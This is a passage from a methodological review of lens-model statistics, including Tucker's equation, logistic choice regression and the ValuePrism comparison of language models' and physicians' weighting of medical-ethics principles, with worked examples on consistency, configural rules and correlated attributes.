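(The ridge penalty here is half the stated number times the squared coefficient.) The data support only a lower limit on the coefficient, so none of these figures measures the model's consistency. A coefficient below 3.4 would produce 90 identical choices less than 5 percent of the time, so the researcher can report "at least 3.4".

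Separation also leaves the proportions of the weights partly undetermined, because many sets of weights may put the same patient first in every pair. Repeating the same pairs won't help, so the researcher needs new pairs close to the point where the model's choice switches. If a model gives the appointment to a patient who is one point more urgent but 1.9 points worse on benefit, and chooses the other patient when the gap in benefit is 2.1, then a point of urgency is worth between 1.9 and 2.1 points of benefit. For a perfectly consistent judge, a few searches for these switching points can determine the policy more precisely than hundreds of random pairs.

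The form of the rule can be uncertain too. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) studies judges who accept any option that meets a minimum number of criteria. If such a judge makes almost no errors, a regression with only separate effects can represent the rule as well as one with only interactions.

The nurse study from the previous section shows how easily a perfect fit can mislead. With four cues and 20 distinct cases, Yang and colleagues' logistic regressions reproduced the judgments of more than half of the nurses almost perfectly, with a median of 0.999 on their analogue of *R*. Random answers would produce a perfect fit only about 1 percent of the time, so the nurses were using the cues. But their repeat consistency averaged 0.78, which means that many of them were inconsistent when they judged the same case again.

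### Tucker's equation with yes-or-no choices

Tucker's equation remains exact if the researcher fits ordinary least squares to the ones and zeros. Its derivation requires only that both judges' predictions be weighted sums of the attributes and that both judges' residuals be uncorrelated with every attribute, so the judgments need not be continuous.

Logistic regression meets the second condition, because its residuals are also uncorrelated with the attributes, but it doesn't meet the first. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Logistic regression*, the weighted sum gives the log-odds, which a further formula converts into a probability. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the weighted sum increases, so residuals that are uncorrelated with the sum can still be correlated with the probabilities.

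An example with three equally common pairs shows this. Suppose the pairs differ in urgency by 0, 1 and 2 points, and the language model's average residuals are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. These residuals add up to zero and don't correlate with urgency. If a straight line predicted the expert's choice probabilities as 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, multiplying each probability by its residual and adding the products would give 0.05 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0. A logistic curve might instead predict 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which would make the sum −0.03, so the middle terms in Tucker's derivation would no longer vanish.

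Yang and colleagues use a version of the equation, due to Thomas Stewart, that keeps them:

$$r_a=G\,s_Es_M+C\,u_Eu_M+C_2\,s_Eu_M+C_3\,u_Es_M$$

For each judge, *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities divided by that of the actual choices, and *u* is the same ratio for the residuals. *C*₂ is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the model's residuals, and *C*₃ is the correlation between the expert's residuals and the model's predictions. In the nurse study, which used patients' outcomes in place of an expert, the averages for written cases give about 0.47 for the first term, 0.01 for the second, 0.002 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The fourth term, which Tucker's equation omits, was larger than the contribution of unmodelled agreement.

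Least squares keeps the equation simple, but it can make perfectly consistent judges look inconsistent. Suppose two judges apply identical weights without any error, and their weighted sums follow a bell curve. They agree on every pair, so *r*ₐ is 1. But their choices jump from 0 to 1, which a straight line can't fit exactly, so *R* is only 0.80 for each judge. Tucker's equation then attributes 0.64 of the agreement to the shared linear policy and 0.36 to unmodelled agreement, even though the judges share only their weights.

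Hamm and Yang (2017), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, compared four ways of handling the problem on the same data:

| Method | Judgments | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes or no, least squares | yes or no, least squares |
| Logistic | yes or no, logistic regression | yes or no, logistic regression |
| Confidence-adjusted | yes or no combined with a confidence rating, least squares | yes or no, least squares |
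| Hybrid | yes or no combined with a confidence rating, least squares | yes or no, logistic regression |

The logistic version accounted for the largest share of accuracy and the linear version for the smallest. But the logistic version was the most vulnerable to correlated cues when there were few cases. Hamm and Yang found that the choice of method changed which cue ranked as most important for up to a quarter of the participants. In a 2022 Brunswik Society newsletter, they describe the advantages of the more general equation as rather small in these data and in two of Beckstead's data sets.

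Beckstead used the same equation to compare two kinds of answer from the same clinician, a numerical judgment of risk and a yes-or-no decision to act. Some clinicians' decisions followed their own risk judgments closely even when those judgments were inaccurate. The same analysis could show whether a language model's ratings and choices come from the same weights. In the hiring study, they came from different weights.

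For triage, it makes sense to estimate the weights with logistic regression and compare their proportions directly. The researcher can also run the least-squares version as a check or, if both judges rated the strength of each choice, apply Tucker's equation to those ratings.

### ValuePrism

ValuePrism, the benchmark behind the clinical dilemmas in the opening section, is the fullest application so far of the logistic choice model to language models' values. (It has the same name as the older collection of everyday dilemmas mentioned in the previous section.) Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), whose study was titled *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* in an earlier version, coded each dilemma by four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

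GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the ethics literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 that remained. Each case offers two courses of action. In one case, a physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting one option's scores from the other's gives four differences, one for each principle, which range from −2 to 2 and serve as the attributes in the regression. The benchmark excludes cases where one option has only advantages and the other only disadvantages. The scores don't record how serious a violation is, so a brief delay in telling a patient something and a forced operation could both count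 as −1 for autonomy.

Each of the 12 models answered each case ten times in January 2026, at temperature 1. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the recommendation. A human reviewer agreed with the extracted recommendation on all 50 replies in a random sample. Only 9 of the 6,000 replies were refusals. The 25 physicians, all practising in the United States, answered each case once.

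Chandak and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices, leaving out the intercept because they had randomised the order of the options. Randomising stops position bias from systematically favouring one principle, but the bias still adds noise. For the models, they also fixed the order when they built each case, so any position bias would have recurred in all ten answers. Including an intercept would have added one parameter.

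To turn the coefficients into shares that add up to 1, the researchers used a *softmax*:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}$$

Here *w*ᵥ is the fitted coefficient for principle *v*, and *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the largest coefficient dominates. *T* is unrelated to the language model's own temperature. They chose *T* with a *recovery test*, a simulation like the one suggested in the previous section for planning the number of pairs. They simulated 500 judges with known weights, which ranged from nearly equal to almost entirely concentrated on one principle, and had each judge answer every case 100 times. Of the 50 temperatures they tried, 0.262 brought the recovered shares closest to the true ones.

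They measured the distance between two profiles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. On this measure, the average error in the recovery test was 0.013. To find the normal range for physicians, they repeatedly compared each physician with the pooled votes of the others. The median distance was 0.053, and 95 percent of the distances were below 0.147. The four outlying models from the opening section were further from the pooled physicians than that:

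| Judge | Autonomy (%) | Beneficence (%) | Nonmaleficence (%) | Justice (%) | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 44 | 29 | 15 | 13 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 0.043 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 59 | 17 | 18 | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 13 | 16 | 32 | 39 | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 43 | 9 | 40 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 14 | 0.176 |

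When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its distance was 0.141, just inside the physicians' range. It gave autonomy a weight of 12 percent, twice as much as GPT-5.2 did, and changed the recommendation on 6 of the 50 cases.

The profiles depend heavily on the tags. Eight physicians coded the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an option affected a principle at all. The researchers changed a tag only when a majority of the new coders chose a different one, which was the case for 38 of the 400 tags. Those changes were enough to give half of the 12 models a different top principle, and only two models kept all four principles in the same order. The comparison with physicians changed less. Gemini and Mistral remained the closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok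 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest.

Separation wasn't a problem even though the models usually repeated their answers, and Firth's penalty barely changed the profiles. This is probably because no weighted sum of the tags could account for all of the answers. GPT-5.2's profile implies that its coefficients for beneficence and autonomy differ by 0.63. If one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and nothing else is at stake, the regression would predict a 78 percent chance of choosing the first. Yet GPT-5.2 gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 80 percent of the cases. The size of its coefficients therefore mostly reflects how well the tags predict its choices, and is weak evidence of whether it repeats them.

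The ten answers per case cause another problem. Chandak and colleagues tested whether each judge's four weights were equal, and rejected equality for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. But if a model gives the same answer ten times, counting all ten multiplies the test statistic by ten without adding any information about the model's priorities. The test was therefore much more likely to reject equal weights for a model that answered consistently than for a physician with the same policy.

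### What the softmax does to a policy

The softmax doesn't preserve the proportions of the weights. At a temperature of 1, it gives urgency a share of 0.63 for the expert in the triage example and 0.48 for model X, although they have the same policy. At ValuePrism's temperature of 0.262, the shares are 0.98 and 0.83. The distance between the two profiles is then 0.05, about the same as the distance between a typical physician in the study and the others.

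It can also give different policies the same profile, because adding a constant to every coefficient doesn't change the result. A judge with coefficients of (3, 2, 1.5) gets the same profile as the expert. But if one patient is 5 points more urgent and the other would benefit 8 points more, the expert favours the first patient (10 against 8) and this judge favours the second (16 against 15).

The recovery test couldn't have revealed the first fault, because the weights of all 500 simulated judges added up to 1 and their errors all had the same scale. Take a simulated judge with true weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With unlimited data, the method would give the top principle these shares:

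| Size of the judge's errors | Coefficient on the top principle | Share after the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large as in the test | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| As in the test | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Twice as large | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The true share is 0.50 in every row. A better recovery test would give each policy several levels of noise, include position bias and wrong tags, and use as many answers as the real judges gave. The simulated judges made 5,000 choices each, while each physician made 50. With 50 choices, a principle's coefficient would have a standard error of at least 0.28 if the options always differed by one tag on that principle. An error of that size could almost triple the principle's share relative to the others.

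Some of the spread among physicians is therefore estimation error. When Chandak and colleagues used a multilevel model, which reduces this error, the same four models stood out. Four others, including Claude Opus 4.5, each had a probability of 0.88 to 0.94 of lying beyond 95 percent of the physicians.

The multilevel model also raised the physicians' own share for autonomy from 44 to 56 percent. Multiplying all the pooled coefficients by 1.7 would have had almost the same effect on autonomy, so the increase is little evidence of a change in priorities. Pooling treats disagreement among physicians as random variation in their choices, which shrinks the coefficients and flattens the profile.

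A flat profile also makes a judge look moderate. Someone who decided every case by coin toss would have coefficients of zero and a share of 25 percent for each principle. Their distance from the pooled physicians would be 0.043, the same as Mistral's and smaller than that of most individual physicians. Of the 12 models, only Gemini was clearly closer. Sonar Pro ranks the four principles in the reverse order from the physicians, yet it is closer to them than Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 are, partly because its profile is flatter.

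The finding about autonomy still holds, because autonomy ranks first for the pooled physicians and last for the four outlying models, and a change of scale cannot reverse a ranking. How far each model is from the physicians and which models count as typical are much less certain.

A simple alternative is to divide each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients' absolute values. The expert and model X then both have shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and model Y has the same shares in reverse order. Negative weights keep their sign, which the softmax hides. The researcher should report the overall size of the coefficients separately, with its uncertainty. For the coin-tosser, that size would be close to zero, so readers would know not to interpret the shares.

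## Telling inconsistency apart from reasoning the linear model misses

A low *R* means that a weighted sum of the coded attributes predicts a judge's answers poorly, which can happen even when the judge is consistent. The judge may answer differently when the same case is repeated, may react to the order of the patients or the wording of the question, or may consistently follow something that the weighted sum leaves out. If a language model does the last of these, its policy differs from the one its captured weights describe, and making its answers more repeatable wouldn't bring it any closer to the expert.

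### What repeated cases reveal

Suppose a judge scores a set of patient pairs and, some time later, scores the same pairs again. Each score has three parts:

$$Y = L + S + e$$

*L* is the prediction of the judge's fitted regression, *S* is a departure from it that recurs whenever the pair does, and *e* is noise that differs each time. If the scores have a variance of 1, the variance of *L* is *R*². *L* and *S* come back unchanged at the second showing and the noise doesn't, so the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the variance of *L* plus the variance of *S*. This is the *retest correlation*, *r*ₜₜ, and it gives

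$$\text{noise}=1-r_{tt}, \qquad \text{steady unmodelled share}=r_{tt}-R^2$$

For medicine, Kaufmann and colleagues report an average *R* of 0.81 and assume a retest correlation of 0.73. The table compares these values with those of a hypothetical language model that has the same *R*.

| | Clinician | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Retest correlation | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum (*R*²) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
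| Steady unmodelled share | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Noise | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The clinician's scores vary when the same case is repeated, but otherwise follow a weighted sum closely. The language model gives nearly the same score each time, yet a third of the variation in its scores comes from something the weights don't describe. Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index, which measures consistency only by repeats, would rate this model as highly consistent.

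Averaging repeated answers before fitting the regression shows the same difference. With five answers per pair, the clinician's *R* would rise from 0.81 to 0.91 because much of the noise cancels out, while the language model's would rise only to 0.82.

Twenty repeated pairs are plenty for estimating the model's retest correlation, *r*, but too few for the clinician's. The standard error is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of repeated pairs, which gives 0.009 for the model and 0.11 for the clinician. The clinician's standard error is larger than the clinician's whole unmodelled share, and reducing it to 0.03 would take about 240 repeats.

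The split needs an adjustment for yes-or-no choices. As the previous section showed, a judge who applies a weighted sum without error gets an *R* of only 0.80 when the researcher fits a straight line to the choices. The formula would then give a steady unmodelled share of 0.36 for a judge who has no hidden rule. The researcher should replace *R*² with the squared correlation between the choices and the probabilities that a logistic regression predicts for new pairs. For such a judge, this value can come close to 1.

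### How firm the clinicians' figures are

Kaufmann and colleagues pooled the studies with a method developed by the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. The basic version averages the results, weighting each task by its number of judges, and accounts only for sampling error. The extended version also estimates what the correlations would be without measurement error in the judgments and the standard. It divides an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of each noisy measure. For *R* in medicine, this gives 0.81/√0.73, or about 0.95, close to the 0.96 they report.

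| Medical average | Corrected for sampling error | Also corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the standard (*r*ₐ) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Matching index (*G*) | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Linear consistency of the judge (*R*ₛ) | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Predictability of the standard | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The corrected *R*ₛ expresses the same split as the earlier table, in which a weighted sum accounts for about 90 percent of what remains after the noise is removed.

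The correction to *G* is much harder to defend. *G* compares the predictions of two regressions, and noise in the judgments doesn't systematically change the proportions of the fitted weights. As Dawes (1972) explains in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, random error lowers every attribute's correlation with the judgments by the same factor, so it shrinks all the standardised weights in proportion. Estimating the weights from few cases does lower *G*, but how much depends on the number of cases as well as the noise.

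The corrected values are also inconsistent with each other. Multiplying the last three figures in the right-hand column gives 0.72, far above the corrected agreement of 0.53. Unmodelled agreement, which Kaufmann and colleagues left out because it is usually small, can't explain the difference, since even a *C* of −1 would lower the total only to 0.61. Averages over different studies needn't satisfy Tucker's equation exactly, but a discrepancy this large suggests that the method corrected for the same noise more than once. A *G* of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence that clinicians' weights were better than they looked.

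Most of the reliabilities came from outside the studies themselves. According to Kaufmann's dissertation, only three of the 31 studies reported any, and only one of the three was medical. In that study, nine nuclear medicine physicians judged the probability of coronary artery disease, and their retest correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. For the other medical studies, Kaufmann took 0.73 from Robert Ashton's review of professional judgment. This is the midpoint between 0.76 for medical doctors and 0.70 for clinical psychologists.

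The clinicians' unmodelled share depends heavily on this choice. It would be 0.04 with the psychologists' figure, 0.10 with the doctors' and 0.27 with the highest of the nuclear medicine physicians' correlations. Even a single study's reliability can matter a lot. One study of students had reported a retest reliability of 0.09, and when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced it with 0.90, the corrected agreement for students in education fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

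The average *R* has problems too. Nearly half of its weight comes from one study of 123 physicians in intensive care, and five of the ten tasks concerned personality or psychiatric diagnosis. Small samples also inflate *R*. With 30 cases and five cues, as in the heart failure study, the usual adjustment for this would lower an *R*² of 0.66 to 0.58 and double the unmodelled share to 0.15. Clinicians' judgments do contain noise, since rheumatologists and nurses also changed their answers on repeated cases, but it is much less certain how much consistent reasoning the linear models missed.

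### Separating order and wording from the policy

A high retest correlation doesn't prove that a judge has a stable policy. A program that converts the text of each pair into a number by an arbitrary formula, then picks patient A if the number is even, would repeat every answer perfectly, but changing one comma could change its choice. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, suggest that language models annotate more consistently than people because their internal representations of cues and weights are more stable. This explanation may be right, but identical answers to identical prompts are poor evidence for it.

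The researcher therefore needs two retest correlations. For *r*_same, the judge sees each pair twice in exactly the same version. For *r*_new, the researcher draws the order of the patients and the wording of the question at random for each showing. The variance then splits into four parts:

| Source | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *R*² | 0.66 |
| Steady use of something else | *r*_new − *R*² | 0.12 |
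| Order and wording | *r*_same − *r*_new | 0.20 |
| Noise | 1 − *r*_same | 0.02 |

In this example, *r*_same is 0.98 and *r*_new is 0.78, so most of what looked like a hidden rule is a reaction to presentation. The program with the arbitrary formula would have an *r*_same of 1 and an *r*_new near zero.

Reversing the order at every second showing would distort the result, though it seems simpler than drawing the order at random. A preference for the first-listed patient would push the two answers in opposite directions, and the correlation would fall by twice the share that position accounts for.

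Published tests of position effects often don't repeat each comparison in the same order, which makes their results hard to interpret. The three small models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* failed to reverse their verdicts in 25, 44 and 76 percent of cases when the order was swapped. A model that tossed a coin would fail in 50 percent of cases, and noise alone could not push the rate higher. The model at 76 percent must therefore have been following position, but the other two could have been following position, answering erratically or both.

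The position coefficients in *BayesJudge* suggest how much newer models vary in their sensitivity to option order. If the coefficients are log-odds, order would account for 68 percent of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between equally good options, compared with 0.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the options were always shown in the same order, Claude Haiku 4.5 would repeat most of these choices, and they would look like steady preferences.

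Presentation can also change the weights themselves, as the switch from scoring to ranking did in the hiring study. Averaging over the two formats would produce weights that describe neither, so it is worth fitting each one separately and comparing the proportions before pooling.

Group agreement doesn't separate these sources either. In one study, He and colleagues replaced each human annotator in a group in turn with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement stayed about the same. It did for film ratings (*p* = 0.004), but they couldn't establish equivalence for fact-checks of political claims (*p* = 0.155). The clinician and the language model in the opening table would do equally well on a test like this if they had the same *G* with the other annotators and no unmodelled agreement, even though one disagrees because of noise and the other because it follows its own rule.

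### The search for configural use

Experts often say that they interpret one fact in light of others. For example, a radiologist might take an ulcer's irregular edge seriously only if the ulcer is also large. This is called *configural use*, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another.

In the 1960s Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer tested whether nine radiologists used X-ray signs configurally when judging whether gastric ulcers were malignant. They used analysis of variance, which separates the average effect of each sign from the extra effect of particular combinations. According to *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), the radiologists did use signs configurally in many instances, but a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

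Slovic then tried the method on two stockbrokers. Stockbrokers claim to look for complex patterns in their indicators. Each broker rated 128 invented companies described by 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins.

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to single factors | 72% | 80% |
| Variance due to combinations | 7% | 5% |
| Combinations as a share of the total size of effects | 27% | 19% |

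The last two rows describe the same judgments, but variance depends on squared effects, which makes small effects look even smaller. If one factor moves a rating by 2 points and a combination moves it by 0.5, the combination makes up 20 percent of the total movement but only 6 percent of the squared movement. Slovic preferred the unsquared measure, partly because it better matched the brokers' own accounts of what mattered to them.

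Some of the combinations were probably real. Broker A liked a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low yield when they were rising, and explained that a growing company should be reinvesting its money. Two other combinations appeared in both brokers' judgments in almost identical form. But 11 factors make 55 possible pairs, and a 5 percent significance threshold would flag about three of them by chance. The brokers also gave their explanations after seeing the graphs, when it is easy to think of a plausible reason for a pattern.

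The share of variance can be a dangerous summary of a language model's value judgments. Suppose a model follows the expert's weights except in the 2 pairs out of 100 where one patient has a severe disability, and in those it always chooses the other patient. This rule would barely affect *R*, but it would decide both of those pairs.

### Why a weighted sum fits so well

In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer asked whether studies like these could have detected configural use. Nobody knows the true rule a real judge follows, so his group programmed a computer to follow 11 known rules. The simulated judges rated every combination of three cues with four levels each. The researchers then added varying amounts of error to the ratings and analysed them as if a person had made them.

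One simulated judge multiplied the cues together. A weighted sum still correlated 0.88 with its error-free ratings. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two cues, *x* and *y*, each scored from 0 to 3:

$$xy = 1.5x + 1.5y - 2.25 + (x-1.5)(y-1.5)$$

Everything before the last term is a weighted sum plus a constant. Over the 16 combinations, this linear part accounts for 78 percent of the variance (*R* = 0.88). If the scores ran from 1 to 4 instead, it would account for 91 percent, although the judge would still be multiplying. Once Rorer added realistic error, most of the interactions would no longer have been statistically significant. His group concluded that a good linear fit doesn't show that people think linearly.

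Dawes gives two reasons why linear models so often fit well. First, most attributes push a judgment in the same direction regardless of the other attributes' values, and a weighted sum approximates almost any rule with that property. More urgency, for instance, seldom counts against a patient. Second, errors in reading the attributes blur sharp rules. If a judge accepts only cases that pass a cutoff on both of two scores, the boundary between acceptance and rejection has a square corner. Misreading the scores rounds off that corner, so the boundary looks more like a straight line.

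The approximation fails when one attribute reverses the meaning of another, as profit margins did for Broker A's view of dividends. Rorer's institute had searched for such reversals for more than ten years and found very few good examples. Dawes's point about misread attributes may apply less to language models, because a model that receives urgency as a number can read it exactly. A sharp cutoff in its policy would then stay sharp. The good linear fits for clinicians are therefore only a rough guide to how linear a language model's policy will be.

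Fairley, Pearl and Verducci (1987), in *The Penalty for Assuming that a Monotone Regression is Linear*, derive an upper bound on the variance that any rising curve can explain. When the predictor and the judgments have distributions of the same shape, a straight line explains *r*² of the variance and a rising curve can explain at most *r*. For the language model in the opening table, with the weighted sum as the predictor, a rising curve could increase the explained share from 0.66 to at most 0.81. The steady part of the scores makes up 0.98 of the variance, so at least 0.17 must come from something else, such as interactions, an attribute that nobody coded, or order and wording.

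### Sequential rules

Some judges may consider cues one at a time instead of adding them up. One of Rorer's simulated admissions officers looked at the most trusted cue first, accepted applicants who scored high on it, rejected those who scored low, and moved to the next cue only for those in between. Sequential rules like this were the main exception to the close linear fits.

Suppose each cue has four equally common levels and only the top and bottom levels can decide the verdict, which is neutral if all three cues are intermediate. A weighted sum of the levels then correlates with the decisions at *R* = 0.82, even though the judge never makes an error. The steady language model in the opening table has almost exactly this profile. A decision tree, which splits the cases by one cue at a time, could reproduce the rule perfectly.

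The evidence on human experts is less clear. Slovic describes work by Benjamin Kleinmuntz, who had clinical psychologists and neurologists think aloud while they made diagnoses. He then turned their reports into branching computer programs. Other researchers mostly failed to find configural use in the judgments themselves. Slovic was unsure whether clinicians didn't use patterns or the statistical methods couldn't detect them, and Rorer's simulations make the second explanation plausible.

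In pairwise choices, some sequential rules can't be distinguished from a weighted sum. Suppose a judge always picks the more urgent patient, looks at benefit only when urgency is tied, and looks at remaining life only when both are tied. If each attribute has three levels one point apart, weights of 9, 3 and 1 produce the same choices, so regression and this rule would fit equally well however many pairs the judge saw.

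A rule with a threshold does leave a trace. Suppose the judge goes by urgency only if the patients differ by at least two points, and otherwise goes by benefit:

| Patient A, compared with B | Threshold rule chooses | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point more urgent, 1 point less benefit | B | depends on the weights |
| 2 points more urgent, 2 points less benefit | A | the same patient as in the first row |

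Doubling every difference doubles the weighted difference and can't change its sign, so no set of weights fits both choices. The same rule can give a steady judge circular preferences. With urgency and benefit scores of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the judge prefers the second patient to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Pairs built this way can test for a threshold with far fewer judgments than a large random set.

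### Finding what the weights leave out

The simplest check is to add interaction terms to the regression. In a pairwise design, the researcher has to multiply the attributes within each patient and then take the difference. In the opening example, patient A scores 8 for urgency and 4 for benefit, and patient B scores 5 and 6. The products are 32 and 30, so the interaction term is 2, or −2 if the patients swap places. Multiplying the differences instead gives 3 × −2 = −6 in either order. A term that keeps the same sign when the patients swap can only capture a preference for the patient listed first or second, so it can't represent a preference for one kind of patient.

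With three attributes there are only three two-way interactions, and 90 pairs may be enough to detect a strong one. With many attributes, the researcher should choose a few plausible interactions before seeing the data and test them on new pairs.

A language model can supply enough answers to fit a more flexible method, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees and doesn't need a list of interactions in advance. The flexible method and the linear model have to be compared on held-out pairs, because a flexible method can memorise noise. All repeats and versions of a pair must stay on the same side of the split, or the forest will reproduce answers from its training data. A method that uses only the patients' attributes can explain at most *r*_new of the variance in single answers, so the limit for a clinician with a retest correlation of 0.73 is 73%.

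The hiring study shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. The random forest left 7 percent of the variance in the language model's scores unexplained, slightly less than the weighted sum did. Since the scores hardly varied when the model repeated them, noise can't account for much of that 7 percent. The model was probably responding consistently to details of particular projects or profiles that neither method captured.

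| *r*_same | *r*_new | Flexible method on new pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No better than the weighted sum | Noise |
| High | Low | No better | Order, wording or incidental details |
| High | High | Better | Interactions, curves or thresholds in the coded attributes |
| High | High | No better, with *R*² well below *r*_new | An attribute nobody coded, or a rule too rare to learn |

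The models in ValuePrism hardly varied their answers on repeats, but the ethical tags predicted many of those answers poorly, so these models would fall in one of the last three rows. We can't tell which from the data because the researchers kept the order and wording of each case the same.

Unmodelled agreement, *C*, indicates whether the expert shares whatever the weights leave out. Its size is easy to misread, because noise dilutes it. The largest value it can reach is

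$$C_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{r_{tt,E}-R_E^2}{1-R_E^2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{r_{tt,M}-R_M^2}{1-R_M^2}}$$

where each fraction is the steady part of a judge's residuals. For the clinician in the opening table it is 0.21, and for the language model 0.94. If the two followed exactly the same hidden rule, *C* would be only 0.45, and for two such clinicians it would be 0.21. A *C* of 0.20 between two clinicians could therefore mean that they share nearly all of their unmodelled reasoning. The low averages in the clinical literature are no proof that such reasoning is absent.

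A positive *C* can also come from coding errors, as explained earlier, or from how the pairs are presented. If both judges favour the first-listed patient and see the pairs in the same order, their residuals will correlate even if they share no reasoning. Adding a position term to both regressions removes this source of correlation.

When *C* is near zero and most of the model's residual variance is noise, the model may have the expert's weights but apply them inconsistently. If *r*_new is high instead, the model is consistently using something the expert isn't, and it has a different policy even when *G* is 1. To find out what that is, the researcher can average the model's answers to each pair over all versions, subtract the weighted sum's prediction, and read the cases where the gap is largest. If many of these cases mention a worried daughter, the researcher can write matched pairs with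 and without her and measure the effect directly.

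## Reading the matching index when attributes are correlated

A language model can reverse a clinician's priorities and still have a *G* of 0.92 with that clinician. On a different set of pairs, the same two judges with the same weights can have a *G* below zero. Most of the examples so far assumed that the attribute differences were uncorrelated and varied equally, which avoids this problem but is rarely true of real patients.

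### From weights to *G*

Each judge's prediction is a weighted sum of the attribute differences. Write *w*ᵢ for the expert's weight on attribute *i* and *v*ᵢ for the model's. The correlation between the two sums is then

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_iv_js_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_js_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j v_iv_js_{ij}}}$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the differences in attributes *i* and *j* across the pairs, and *s*ᵢᵢ is the variance of attribute *i*. (If the researcher fitted the choices with logistic regression, this is the correlation between the weighted sums, not between the probabilities.) The formula is shorter in matrix notation, which Castellan, in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, applied to the lens model in 1973. With Σ for the table of covariances, it becomes

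$$G=\frac{w^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

If the differences are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, every term with *i* ≠ *j* disappears and the variance cancels, leaving the cosine between the two lists of weights.

*G* equals the cosine for every pair of judges only if the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Suppose one judge uses only urgency and another uses only benefit. Their cosine is 0 and their *G* is the correlation between urgency and benefit, so the two measures match only if that correlation is 0. Judges with weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on these attributes also have a cosine of 0, but the numerator of their *G* is the variance of urgency minus the variance of benefit, so the two variances must be equal.

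Unlike *G*, the cosine depends on the attributes' units. The judges in the opening example have weights of (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) when remaining life is in decades, which gives a cosine of 0.64. If the researcher measures remaining life in years, the last weights become 0.1 and 0.3 and the cosine rises to 0.88, although neither judge has changed any decision. *G* stays the same because the variance of remaining life changes along with the weights. Anyone who reports a cosine should first put the attributes on a stated scale, for example by dividing each one by its standard deviation among real patients.

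### Two judges with reversed priorities

Suppose the expert gives urgency a weight of 0.8 and benefit 0.2, and the model does the reverse. If both differences have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the formula reduces to

$$G=\frac{0.32+0.68\rho}{0.68+0.32\rho}$$

The table also shows how often the two attributes favour different patients and how often the judges choose different patients, assuming the differences follow a bell curve and both judges are perfectly consistent.

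| Correlation | Cosine | *G* | Attributes conflict | Judges disagree | Judges disagree when attributes conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 20% of pairs | 13% of pairs | 61% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 50% | 34% | 69% |
| −0.5 | 0.47 | −0.04 | 67% | 51% | 77% |

The expert's weighted sum can be written as 0.5 times the total of the urgency and benefit differences, plus 0.3 times the gap between them (urgency minus benefit). The model's sum is the same except that it subtracts the gap term instead of adding it, so the judges agree about the total and disagree only about the gap. *G* moves so much because a positive correlation makes the total vary more and the gap vary less, which lets the total dominate both sums. At a correlation of 1, urgency and benefit would effectively be the same attribute, and any two judges with positive weights would have a *G* of 1.

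The last column changes much less than *G*. In all three sets, these judges disagree on most pairs whose attributes conflict, and a high correlation mainly makes such pairs rarer.

A *G* near zero can also mislead readers into thinking that the model's values are unrelated to the expert's. When urgency and benefit correlate at −0.5, *G* is near zero even though both judges want urgent patients and patients who would benefit to be seen first.

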